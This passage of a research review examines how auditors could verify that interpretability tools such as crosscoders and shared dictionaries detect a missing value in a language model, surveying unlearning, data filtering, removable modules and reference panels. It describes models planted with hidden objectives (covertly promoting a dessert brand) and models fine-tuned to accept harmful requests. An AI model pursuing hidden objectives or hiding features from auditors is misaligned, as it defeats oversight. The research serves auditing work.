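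Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, but they caution that they tried only one set of facts learned in fine-tuning. Learning something in fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that unlearning will delete it, because the facts that Xiang and colleagues recovered also came from fine-tuning. Kaleem couldn't check the result for gradient difference, because the method damaged both small models' general ability too much before they had forgotten enough.

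Results for image generators are more discouraging. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) retrained generators on a few images of a concept that the generators had supposedly forgotten. For nudity, they measured how often a detector found it in images generated from a set of prompts, as a percentage of the original model's rate. Retraining raised this figure from 20% to 68% for the unlearning method ESD and from 9% to 25% for MACE. Polowczyk and colleagues propose that slow recovery reflects a deeper change to the model's representations. With a third method, SHS, nudity didn't return at all on this measure, but SHS had ruined the generator, whose image-quality score was 129, compared with 17 for the original (lower is better).

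A model ruined by unlearning is of little use for testing a crosscoder. It would lack thousands of concepts besides the unlearned one, so almost any method would find something missing.

### Which models deserve the label "absent"

Nearly all this evidence is about facts, and a concern such as regard for bystanders is harder to remove cleanly. A base model probably learns about harm to strangers from many kinds of text, so what it learns is more like the pretrained facts that came back than the birthdays that didn't. Removal is also harder to test, because retraining on some examples can teach the concern itself. Deeb and Roger give this as the reason their test doesn't cover general abilities. So none of the methods described here justifies labelling an unlearned model as lacking regard for bystanders.

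In a narrower case, researchers could provisionally call a feature removed. They could teach a model an artificial feature in fine-tuning, then use gradient difference to unlearn it. The term would be justified if the model didn't avoid the old answers and relearned the feature no faster than a copy that was never taught it.

It is much easier to guarantee that a feature has been suppressed than that it has been removed, so many unlearned models are better used as decoys, which are models where the feature seems absent but is still there. The table labels each kind of model.

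| Model | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with the lower layers frozen | Suppressed | The frozen layers compute exactly what they did before |
| EU-k with a small k | Suppressed, if the feature forms below the reset layers | Those layers are also frozen |
| SAE latents subtracted while the model runs | Suppressed | Earlier layers still compute the feature |
| NPO or RMU on the whole model | None, unless further tests agree | Probes and relearning can give opposite results |
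| Gradient difference on something learned in fine-tuning | Provisionally absent, if it passes the checks above | Recovery was close to that of a never-taught model in one experiment |

For the stubble models, a researcher could take last year's 26-layer model, freeze its first 13 layers, and train the rest to stop mentioning bystanders. A crosscoder at layer 13 would receive identical activations from both models, so it should find no exclusive latents. At layer 20, the bystander latent might look exclusive to the original. An auditor who read only layer 20 and reported the feature absent would fail the test.

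Kaleem points out that frozen layers create only one kind of hiding, so an auditor who can detect it could still miss a feature that has been re-encoded. To build a test case for re-encoding, a researcher could silence a feature's latents with a method like that of Ashuach and colleagues, then train new probes on the resulting model. If the new probes can still detect the feature, and erasing what they find changes the model's answers, the model is a good case for checking whether a test that relies on the old latents wrongly reports the feature as removed.

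## How could a test for absence be checked against known cases?

Most unlearned models work better as decoys than as examples of absence. To check whether a test recognises a real absence, researchers also need models that never had the feature, or that lost it in a way that is hard to undo. They can make such models in several ways, and each leaves a different reason to doubt the label "absent".

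### Leaving the text out

The most direct way to create a known case is to remove the relevant text before training starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They listed technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject and flagged every training document that contained two or more of these terms. Their strong filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering.

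The filtered models did no better than chance on the hazardous biology questions when they had to rate each possible answer separately, and their other abilities showed no clear damage. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the subject, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models given safeguards after training, whose safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge.

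This is good evidence that the models lack the knowledge, though the results from multiple-choice tests were less clear. Optimised changes to the activations raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but not their scores when they rated each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models were learning tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while guessing scores 25%. A researcher who checked the label with that test might conclude that a model still had knowledge it had never learned.

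The filtered models could also use the information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. A crosscoder only compares activations on the text it receives. If that text explains how a virus spreads, both models can work out much the same things from it, and there may be little difference to find. The researcher therefore needs text that calls for a fact without stating it.

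The label also covers only specific facts, not the whole topic. Documents with only one listed term stayed in the training data, so the filtered models very probably have a feature for viruses. A crosscoder that classifies this feature as shared is right, but a researcher who had marked everything about viruses "absent" would count it as an error.

A cut-off date is a cruder filter that doesn't need a classifier. A model trained only on text written before 2015 can't have learned who won the 2018 World Cup. Labeling a fact as absent this way is very reliable if nobody could have predicted the fact and the documents are dated correctly. A web page edited after its listed date could include later facts. The label is less reliable for concepts, since people may have described a habit long before it had a name. Two models with different cut-off dates will also differ in many other ways.

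### Keeping knowledge in removable parts

Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one means comparing two separate training runs. Gradient routing avoids this by training one model so that the chosen knowledge collects in certain weights, which researchers then delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Text labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights. On some of the other text, the model ran with those weights set to zero so that it learned to work without them. The remaining, unlabelled text could change all the weights.

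They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia this way, deleted the reserved weights, and measured how long the model took to relearn biology to the level of an ordinary model. The table compares it with three alternatives.

| Model | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 |
| Trained without biology articles | 325 |
| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 350 |
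| Reserved weights deleted | 350 |

By this measure, deleting the weights works about as well as filtering. But the model with deleted weights was also slightly worse at general knowledge, which could have slowed its relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general ability. In the later stages of relearning, it matched the early-stopped model trained without biology articles, so some of its apparent advantage over that kind of filtering may come from being a weaker model.

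They also measured how much knowledge leaks into the other weights when labels are missing. In a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights meant to hold Spanish, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. The leak was probably small because unlabelled Spanish mostly updated the weights that already specialised in it. Still, 965,000 tokens could be enough to learn some common words, and it would be wrong to label those "absent".

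Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module for each subject to every MLP in the model. The output of a layer is

h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σᵢ mᵢEᵢ(h_in),

where Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 when that module is on and 0 when it is off. The model with its virology module on can serve as the reference, and the same model with the module off as the target. Both come from one training run, so the random seed can't explain a difference between them. Setting mᵢ between 0 and 1 restores the ability gradually. A researcher could use this to find out how weak a feature has to become before a crosscoder reports it as gone.

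The label is imperfect here too, because the core in the main experiment, with 800 million parameters, also learned from about half of the batches of virology text. Its own training data included educational web pages, some of which probably discussed viruses. Roland and colleagues tested whether the removed abilities would return by training their models further, but they used only about 0.5 million tokens. They expect more training to bring back part of the ability even in filtered models.

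The results on children's stories show why poor performance on a topic isn't a good label for a missing feature. A model trained without stories in the category "A Deadline or Time Limit" predicted them as well as an ordinary model that was 65% of the way through training. Much of the ability to predict a story comes from general knowledge of language, and other stories in the filtered training data surely mentioned deadlines.

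Missing labels weaken filtering more than they weaken removable modules. With only half the training data labelled, the filtered models predicted the unwanted text as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. The models with removable modules matched an ordinary model that had completed 60%. The modules may therefore provide better examples of absence when nobody can label the text reliably.

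### Copying an unlearned model into a new network

Unlearning can still help produce a model that lacks something. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning, defines the goal as output probabilities close to those of a model retrained without the unwanted data. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reaching that goal would be enough.

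Lee and colleagues trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two nearly agreed. They did the same with a new network that started from random weights. The two copies behaved almost identically, but when both were trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. The new network learned it at about the same speed as the English-only model.

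These two students are useful for checking a test because their outputs match, even though one has suppressed Korean and the other almost certainly never had it. A test that uses only outputs will give the same result for both, so it must be wrong about one of them.

Students copied from ordinary unlearned models also relearned the removed material more slowly than their teachers, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen it. Results were weaker when RMU had removed multiplication and division. That teacher could do only 62% of the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep, and still got 6.8% of the removed problems right. Each student therefore needs its own relearning check before anyone labels it a case of absence.

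A cheaper version starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of a new network:

θ_start = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN.

Here N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. The student keeps all the old weights at α = 0 and none at α = 1. A researcher could vary α to make a series of models in which the capability ranges from suppressed to nearly absent, and see where a test's result changes.

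### Removing a direction, or inventing the activations

The quickest method is to ablate a direction while the model runs. If u is the feature's direction and has length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h · u)u.

After ablating a direction u at one layer, the feature may survive elsewhere or return in later layers, as with concept erasure. The only certain label is therefore "nothing along u at this layer". A test that looks for u at the same layer is bound to pass, so ablation is mainly useful for finding software bugs. Switching off a whole attention head or MLP has a similar weakness, because other components may compute the same feature.

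Artificial activations are the only source with exact labels, because the researcher decides which concepts each "model" contains. In the test on 2,048 such concepts, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that every kind of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones, so a researcher who stops training early could miss a concept that one model lacks. But each of their concepts is a single direction, as crosscoders assume, so good results on this test are only weak evidence about features that curve or depend on a combination of directions.

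### Has anyone scored a crosscoder on a known removal?

*Reviving Your MNEME*, which ran a crosscoder on models before and after unlearning, comes closest to such a check. It used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from three chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, until they scored about 30% on questions about that knowledge. It then used the decoder lengths in each model's crosscoder to identify which latents had changed, had a language model describe them, and grouped the descriptions by subject.

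They then compared these subjects with those where the unlearned model did worse on MMLU, a general exam. Accuracy was between 92% and 98%, compared with 47% for random guessing. Retraining on text that strongly activated the latents partly reversed the damage, which suggests that the latents were related to the damage.

That score is for predicting side effects and doesn't measure whether the crosscoder found the knowledge the researchers set out to remove. They couldn't have called that knowledge absent anyway, since RMU often leaves it recoverable. They also report only accuracy for this experiment, which doesn't separate misses from false alarms. In a related experiment, they report 100% precision for random guessing. That can happen only if every subject it could guess counted as correct, so the test couldn't detect false alarms. If they scored the unlearning experiment in the same way,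 a method that named every subject would have received a perfect score.

Two other papers are less directly relevant. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses a crosscoder to follow how features change as a model learns one task after another. This forgetting is a side effect of training, so nobody has a list of the features that should be missing. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examined latents that indicate whether a model recognises a person or thing. Gradient-ascent methods partly suppressed the latents for known entities but didn't strengthen those for unknown ones. If a model had never heard of a person, the known-entity latents would presumably be weak and the unknown-entity latents strong, so a test for absence could check both.

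The released *Deep Ignorance* models would be an obvious place to try a crosscoder. O'Brien and colleagues published them partly for this kind of research and said that people had hardly studied what ignorance looks like inside a network.

### Four kinds of model pair

A fair check would include both model pairs in which one model lacks a feature and pairs in which it only seems to lack one. The table gives one way to make each kind.

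| Pair | How to make it | Correct answer | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | One model with a subject's module on and off, after a check that relearning is slow | The feature is gone | Overlooking a real loss |
| Suppressed | A bilingual model, and a copy trained to imitate an English-only model | The feature is still there | Treating silence as absence |
| Re-encoded | A model, and a copy trained to keep the old latents silent, where new probes and erasure show that it still uses the feature | The feature is still there in another form | Treating a change of form as absence |
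| No difference | Two models trained on different harmless text, or on the same text with different seeds | Nothing relevant is missing | Inventing a loss |

Each label needs evidence from something other than the test being evaluated. For a suppressed pair, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) suggests one kind of check. It trained probes to distinguish a software licence that a model had memorised from a paraphrase of the same length and style. In the Pythia models, the signal was five to eight standard deviations above what shuffled labels produced. It remained after weight editing and after training on the outputs of a model that had never memorised the text. Because a probe could partly be detecting differences in wording, the researcher should also run it on a model that never saw the licence.

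The random seed can bias the results if it differs more often in one kind of pair than in another. Suppose every absent pair consists of two models trained separately, while every other pair consists of a model and its fine-tuned copy. A test could then get a perfect score just by detecting which models started from different random weights. To prevent this, all four groups should include both closely related and separately trained models. The researcher should also repeat the removal and the crosscoder training with several seeds, because a good result from one run could be due to chance.

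General damage to a test model can also make it hard to tell whether specific knowledge is absent. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a test model has to stay about as capable as the models researchers want to understand, and few of the earlier test models it lists came with a measurement of general chat ability. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tried twelve unlearning settings, and only one met all its limits on damage. Under that setting, activity along the unwanted directions fell from 473 to 65, but the model also left 7 of 25 cybersecurity questions blank, and a blank answer doesn't show whether the model has the knowledge.

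Even a model that still works well can carry traces of the training used to alter it. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025), a classifier using final-layer activations could tell NPO-unlearned models from the originals more than 99% of the time, including on ordinary chat. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found traces of the training topic in 33 fine-tuned models, even on unrelated text, and recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training set.

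A sham removal would control for both problems. If the real case removes regard for bystanders, the sham removes something unrelated, such as knowledge of chess openings, using the same method for the same number of steps and doing about as much general damage. A test that finds the bystander feature missing in both cases has detected only that the model was altered.

Whoever runs the test shouldn't know which kind of pair they are testing, and the check needs enough pairs. If a test makes no mistakes on 20 suppressed pairs, its true error rate on such pairs could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). The test would have to judge 59 such pairs without a mistake to bring that limit below 5%.

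### How many reported losses would be real?

A test can do well on these pairs and still report mostly false absences in an audit, because real losses may be rare. In a hypothetical example, a reference model has 1,000 features and the target model lacks 20 of them. A test that detects 80% of the real absences and wrongly flags 5% of the features still present would report 16 real absences and 49 false ones.

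It correctly flags 0.8 × 20 = 16 features and wrongly flags 0.05 × 980 = 49. Only 16 of the 65 flags are right, or about 25%, and the test misses four real losses. In general, if a fraction π of the features is absent, s is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

The example's scale is plausible, since Anthropic warns that a single comparison can produce thousands of features that seem unique to one model.

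Lowering the false-alarm rate helps most. At 0.5%, about five flags would be wrong and the share of correct flags would rise to 77%. A second test with the same error rates could also help. If the two tests made independent mistakes, about 13 of the 15 features flagged by both would be truly absent. Tests that rely on the same evidence share mistakes, though, so the second would often add much less.

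The 5% is also an average, so it can hide a much higher false-alarm rate for some features. Suppose that 900 of the 980 remaining features are unchanged and the other 80 are suppressed or re-encoded. The 49 false alarms might be 18 from the first group (2%) and 31 from the second (39%). If an auditor suspects the stubble model because it has stopped warning about drivers, the feature in question is either absent or in the second group. If the two were equally likely beforehand, a flag would make absence about 67% likely. Using the 5% average would give 94%, which is far too high. The suppressed and re-encoded pairs therefore need their own error rates.

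### From facts to values

All the language models above lack facts, skills, topics or languages. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works the same way for propensities, such as a tendency to write toxic text or to help with harmful requests. They tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and found that these models didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works better for scientific facts because these are precise and come from a small share of documents, while a model can show a propensity without any precise knowledge. This hypothesis fits both sets of results.

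Regard for bystanders seems closer to a propensity, since it probably comes from many kinds of text. Filtering out all of that text would also remove much of what a model learns about people, so the filtered model would differ from the reference in far more than its regard for bystanders. Removable modules have the same problem. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when the unwanted ability overlaps heavily with ones worth keeping.

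A fact that a model never read is likely to be completely absent, while a concern may have faded only partly, so the detection rate for missing facts probably overstates how well the test would detect missing concerns. False alarms may also be more common for concerns, if fine-tuning suppresses them more often than it deletes them. If the test can't detect that a fact is missing when the model never saw it, it is unlikely to detect that a concern has partly faded.

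Researchers could narrow the gap by inventing a concern, such as protecting an imaginary seabird from bright light. They could write thousands of stories in which people near a harbour dim their lamps because the light harms the bird, and train a small model with a removable module for those stories. The model should advise a harbour owner to dim the lamps when the module is on, but not when it is off. The label would be much more reliable than any label for regard for bystanders, because the bird appears nowhere else in the training data. But the model would already have learned from other text that people protect animals, so turning the module off would remove what it learned about the bird but not the wider concern for animals.

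## What should the reference model be, and what if it lacks the concern too?

In a real audit, nobody knows in advance which models have the missing concern. Comparing the two stubble models could reveal a lost concern for bystanders only because last year's model had it. The table shows when each kind of reference could reveal a missing concern.

| Reference | A concern that the target lost | A concern that never formed |
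|---|---|---|
| The target's base model | Yes, if fine-tuning removed it | No |
| An earlier checkpoint from the same training run | Yes, if it had formed by then | No |
| An earlier release | Yes, if the developer built the target from it | Yes, if the developer trained the target from scratch and the earlier release has the concern |
| A model from another developer | Yes, if that model has it | Yes, if that model has it |
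| A panel of models | Yes, if at least one member has it | Yes, if at least one member has it |

Comparing the target with another developer's model can show that the target lacks the concern, but not whether it lost the concern or never formed it. An auditor who finds such a gap can then look for the concern in the target's own base model.

### References from the same developer

The base model is a good reference for a fine-tuned model because the two share an architecture, a tokenizer and nearly all of their training. But the fine-tuned model can inherit the base model's gaps. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian et al., 2026) examines ten reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Those built from Llama favoured agency (roughly, getting things done), and those built from Gemma favoured communion (getting along with others). The difference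 remained when the fine-tuning was identical, and it was already present in the pretrained models. Comparing one of these reward models with its own base model wouldn't reveal such a leaning, because both models have it.

Checkpoints can reveal a concern that formed and then faded during pretraining, if the auditor picks the right ones. Bayazit and colleagues looked for points where the model's accuracy on grammar or its activations changed quickly. In OLMo-1B, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing until the end of training, at 3 trillion. An auditor who chose checkpoints by test scores alone could miss a concern that faded after accuracy levelled off.

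Finding no exclusive latents between two checkpoints is weak evidence that nothing disappeared. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared Pythia-1.4B at step 71,000 with the finished model and found no exclusive latents using crosscoders with a joint-length penalty or a fixed number of active latents. These crosscoders also found none between layers 12 and 16 of the same model, so the result may reflect their design. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) instead retrains a dictionary on each successive checkpoint, which makes changes in feature direction easier to see but requires the same architecture and vocabulary throughout.

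An earlier release may share the target's gaps even if the developer trained the two separately. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that models from one provider generally prioritise similar values. All the Claude models, for example, gave ethical responsibility high priority. The pattern was weaker for some other values, including social equity and justice.

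### Matching tokens and layers across developers

A model from another developer is less likely to share the gap, but it is harder to compare. One tokenizer may treat "1989" as a single token, while another splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken match the stretches of tokens that cover the same text, then keep only the activation at the last token of each stretch. The matching worked on about 99% of 1,000 texts, and most failures were chats with unusual characters. But the procedure skips special tokens, where Minder and colleagues found many of their chat-only latents, so it could miss a concern that a model computes there. The auditor also has to match layers. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, checked which texts had the most similar activations at each layer of 24 models, and found that layers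 at similar relative depths tended to agree. But layers at different relative depths can also agree. Layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B agreed on seven of one text's ten nearest neighbours, although the first is about 31% of the way through its model and the second about 48%. An auditor should therefore measure which layers correspond instead of relying on relative depth.

Even with good alignment, most differences between developers' models will be irrelevant. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of their exclusive latents didn't capture a meaningful difference in behavior, and they recommend the method for screening.

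### A dictionary built from a panel

With a single reference model, the auditor can't tell whether a difference is peculiar to the target or to the reference. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) compares each new model with a panel of reference models.

They start by training one crosscoder on all k panel members together, with an encoder E and a decoder Dᵢ for each member:

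z = BatchTopK(E(h₁, …, h_k))

ĥᵢ = Dᵢz

Researchers then label the latents and freeze the dictionary, which Wu and Che call an atlas. When a new model arrives, the auditor runs it and the whole panel on the same text. The code z still comes only from the panel. The auditor fits a linear decoder Dₜ that predicts the target's activations from this code, by minimising the unexplained share of their variance. The length of each column of Dₜ shows how strongly the target supports that latent. Finally, the auditor trains a second dictionary on what remains unexplained,

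e = hₜ − Dₜz.

The pool consisted of the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. Wu and Che trained two atlases with 65,536 latents each, one on every model except Mistral and the other on every model except Qwen. They then attached the left-out model to each atlas.

Replacing Mistral's activations with the atlas's reconstruction changed its next-token predictions by a KL divergence of 0.43, about the same as for OLMo, a panel member. For Qwen, the divergence was 1.25, roughly seven times as high as when Qwen was on the panel. The reconstruction left 59% of the variance unexplained for Mistral and 73% for Qwen.

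Wu and Che interpret Qwen's poor fit as a measure of how much of the model lies outside the panel. But a panel member also contributes its own activations to the code, and a new model doesn't. Ognev and colleagues tested how much this matters with their own frozen dictionary. With only a decoder fitted for Gemma 3, the dictionary explained 79.5% as much variance as an SAE trained on Gemma alone. Adding an encoder for Gemma raised this to 98.4%, without changing the dictionary. For Qwen3.5, the figures were 88.1% and 97.2%. So some of what the atlas failed to explain in Qwen could be features that the panel has too.

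To test the second dictionary, Wu and Che planted three hidden objectives in both Mistral and Qwen: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's epicycles, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked latents by how much more active they were on answers that expressed the objective than on control answers. A latent for the planted objective came first in all six runs. On Mistral, the best such latent had an average rank of 12 in an ordinary SAE and 9 in a crosscoder. (They didn't run these two comparisons on Qwen.)

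The atlas had an advantage in the dessert test on Mistral. More than half of the roughly 17,000 tokens its second dictionary learned from came from answers to prompts that triggered the promotion, while the other two methods trained on 400 million tokens, presumably mostly ordinary text. Also, the researchers had added all three objectives to the target.

### What would weak support show?

To find a missing concern, the auditor would look for the opposite pattern, a latent that the panel members support strongly and the target supports weakly. Wu and Che suggest that if the panel consists of vetted safe models, weak support for an active safety latent "can indicate a missing or altered safety mechanism". They don't test this, and their examples show how it could mislead. The table shows four latents from the atlas trained without Qwen.

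| What the latent detects | Qwen's support | Support in the four panel models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests about violence, suicide or explosives | 0.16 | 0.41–0.71 |
| Cyber abuse and sabotage | 0.23 | 0.40–0.59 |
| Hybrid technologies | 0.09 | 0.33–0.69 |
| Design and creative professions | 0.61 | 0.32–0.60 |

The top two rows alone don't show that Qwen lost a concern about harm. Its support for hybrid technologies is even weaker, and that isn't a safety problem. Qwen also refused 74% of a set of harmful requests, while Mistral, which has much stronger support for similar latents in the other atlas, refused 28%. It would be fairer to compare Qwen's support for a harm latent with its support for other latents that fire about as often.

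Strong support can also be misleading, because the fit can assign part of one feature's vector to a correlated latent. Suppose the panel has one latent for roads and another for danger to bystanders, and they always fire together, at equal strength, in the text used for the fit. This year's stubble model represents only roads, with the vector v. Wu and Che's fit penalises the squared lengths of the decoder vectors, so it splits v equally and gives v/2 to each latent. The bystander latent then has half the support of a full road feature, although the model has no bystander feature. The auditor can reduce this error by including plenty of text about empty roads.

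Rare features create the opposite error. For the planted objectives, Wu and Che fitted Mistral's decoder on only 52,622 tokens, which is fewer than the number of latents. A latent that fires once in a million tokens has about a 5% chance of firing in that sample. If it doesn't fire, the penalty sets its decoder vector to zero, even if the target represents the feature.

Giving the target its own encoder lets the auditor check whether a latent fires when given only the target's activations. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) did something similar by translating each model's activations into a common space. When OLMo was added to a dictionary trained on four other models, its active latents overlapped with theirs about as much as theirs did with one another. The encoder can still derive danger from smoke and a road, as a probe can, so it needs the same controls. Training can also hide an omission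 by rewarding agreement between models. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) gives several vision models a shared dictionary and gives each model a private one, but its loss penalises models for activating different shared latents on the same image.

Whether a latent seems exclusive to one model also depends on how much text is sampled. Ognev and colleagues found latents that only one of their four models seemed to use in a sample of 20,000 tokens. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, only 22% of these were still exclusive to one model, while 36% were shared and the rest fell below the threshold for use in all four.

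### When every model has the same gap

What an atlas finds depends on which models are in its panel. Qwen's second dictionary contained a group of latents for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting public order before individual rights. Subtracting their combined direction cut the share of Qwen's answers with a law-and-order framing from 100% to 42%. Wu and Che caution that a panel with models closer to Qwen's origins might have absorbed these latents, so they wouldn't have stood out.

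They also acknowledge that anything common to the whole panel counts as normal. If no panel member has regard for bystanders, the atlas has no latent for it. A target that also lacks it will fit the atlas in this respect, and the second dictionary will have no latent for the missing concern. The gap can show up only if a later target has the concern, which would then appear as peculiar to that target. So when an auditor finds something unusual in a new model, it is worth asking whether the panel should have it too.

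Adding models to the panel helps only if their gaps are independent. If each of four models independently has a 20% chance of lacking a concern, the chance that all four lack it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. But if a common cause, such as similar training text, also has a 10% chance of removing the concern from every model, the chance that they all lack it is at least 10%, however large the panel is.

There is good evidence that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even from different companies. A panel of the best models may therefore be less independent than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Part of this correlation comes from how errors are calculated,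 since two forecasters who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would have perfectly correlated errors.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers a way to choose a more varied panel. The method measures how much space a compression program saves by compressing two models' answers together, after adjusting for how often each character appears. Across 38 models, the pairs with the least in common by this measure still agreed on wrong answers more than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the pairs with the most in common. Nobody has shown that the measure also predicts shared gaps in what models care about.

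Models' choices about values can be even more uniform. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave five American and five Chinese models 3,000 everyday dilemmas in which each option expressed a different value. The value profiles of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or above, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of the human spread is probably noise, since each person answered only about 107 questions. If one of these models gave too little weight to a value, the other nine probably did too. But the models' average profile also correlated with the human average at 0.99, so their uniformity doesn't prove that they lack anything people have.

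### Using people as the reference

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey. The models clustered tightly at or beyond the edge of the human range, and most were further from the nearest country than any two countries were from each other. This doesn't necessarily contradict Huang and colleagues, because a correlation ignores how strongly someone holds their values overall. Comparing these models only with each other would not have revealed their distance from people. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), all six models tested differed from people on 21 of 30 tasks, though not necessarily in the same direction. Both studies compared answers, so an auditor would still have to check whether the models lacked a feature internally.

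People can also supply the list of concerns to look for. Huang and colleagues used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include benevolence and security. Such a list can include a concern that every available model lacks, but *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) warns that any fixed list may overrepresent some moral or cultural perspectives and underrepresent others. Schwartz's values are also very broad. A model could have a feature for benevolence towards its user but none for benevolence towards drivers on a nearby road. Accident reports and fire-safety rules would give the stubble auditor a more specific list.

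Ognev and colleagues show how to use such a list to search a dictionary. They took 13 families of concepts from earlier research, tested each with eight matched pairs of texts, and kept only latents that distinguished the texts in all four models. Most candidates failed, some because they responded to a related topic instead of the concept. An auditor looking for gaps would also keep the latents that worked in only some of the models.

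Another option is to build a probe or steering direction from human-labelled texts, which requires neither a dictionary nor a second model. Jiralerspong and Bricken found their sycophancy direction in Llama this way, along with directions for evil and made-up answers. None of the three had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of their crosscoder's 131,072 latents, so someone who only read the list of latents could have missed them.

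Without a reference model, though, a failed probe is hard to interpret. When last year's stubble model is available, the auditor can first check that the questions and labels produce a working probe on it. If no model has the concern, the probe could fail because the questions are bad. The auditor can partly check for this by writing the same number of similar questions about harm to the farmer, which the model is known to represent, and training a probe on them. If that probe works and the bystander probe doesn't, a general fault in the method is less likely, though the bystander questions could still be poor.

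## Does a missing feature mean a missing value?

Even if last year's stubble model is a good reference, and every test shows that this year's model lacks the earlier model's feature for harm to bystanders, that doesn't prove this year's model has stopped caring about bystanders. A concern also has to affect what a model chooses to do, and a search for missing features mostly shows what the model represents.

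A model can represent a harm without giving it any weight in its decisions. For example, it might answer correctly when asked whether smoke could blind drivers, but ignore that risk when advising a farmer about burning a field. Comparing its features with those of a model that does weigh the risk might reveal no missing feature.

The opposite error is also possible. This year's model might have no separate feature for harm to bystanders because it has a general one for harm to anyone, and it might still tell the farmer to wait for a calm morning. Or it might have learned that advice by rote from farming guides, without any concern for bystanders. It may then fail to give similar advice about a danger the guides don't cover, such as a drone above a crowd.

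### Recognising harm and refusing to help

The best-studied example of this gap is refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the model replies. At each position, they averaged the activations separately for harmful requests the model refused and harmless requests it accepted. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for requests the model wrongly accepted or refused.

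When the model wrongly accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request mostly resembled those for other harmful requests, but its activations at the end of the prompt resembled those for requests it accepts. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. So the activations seem to reflect harmfulness at the end of the request and the decision to refuse at the end of the prompt.

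The difference between the two averages gives a harmfulness direction at the first place and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to distinguish them. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". But "No" is also a typical word in refusals, so the refusal direction might have changed the model's judgement too, and hidden the change by making "No" more likely.

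Zhao and colleagues also trained the models further until they accepted harmful requests, but the measure of harmfulness at the end of the request barely changed. A crosscoder comparing a model before and after this training could therefore correctly show that both versions share a harm feature, even though only the earlier version refused harmful requests.

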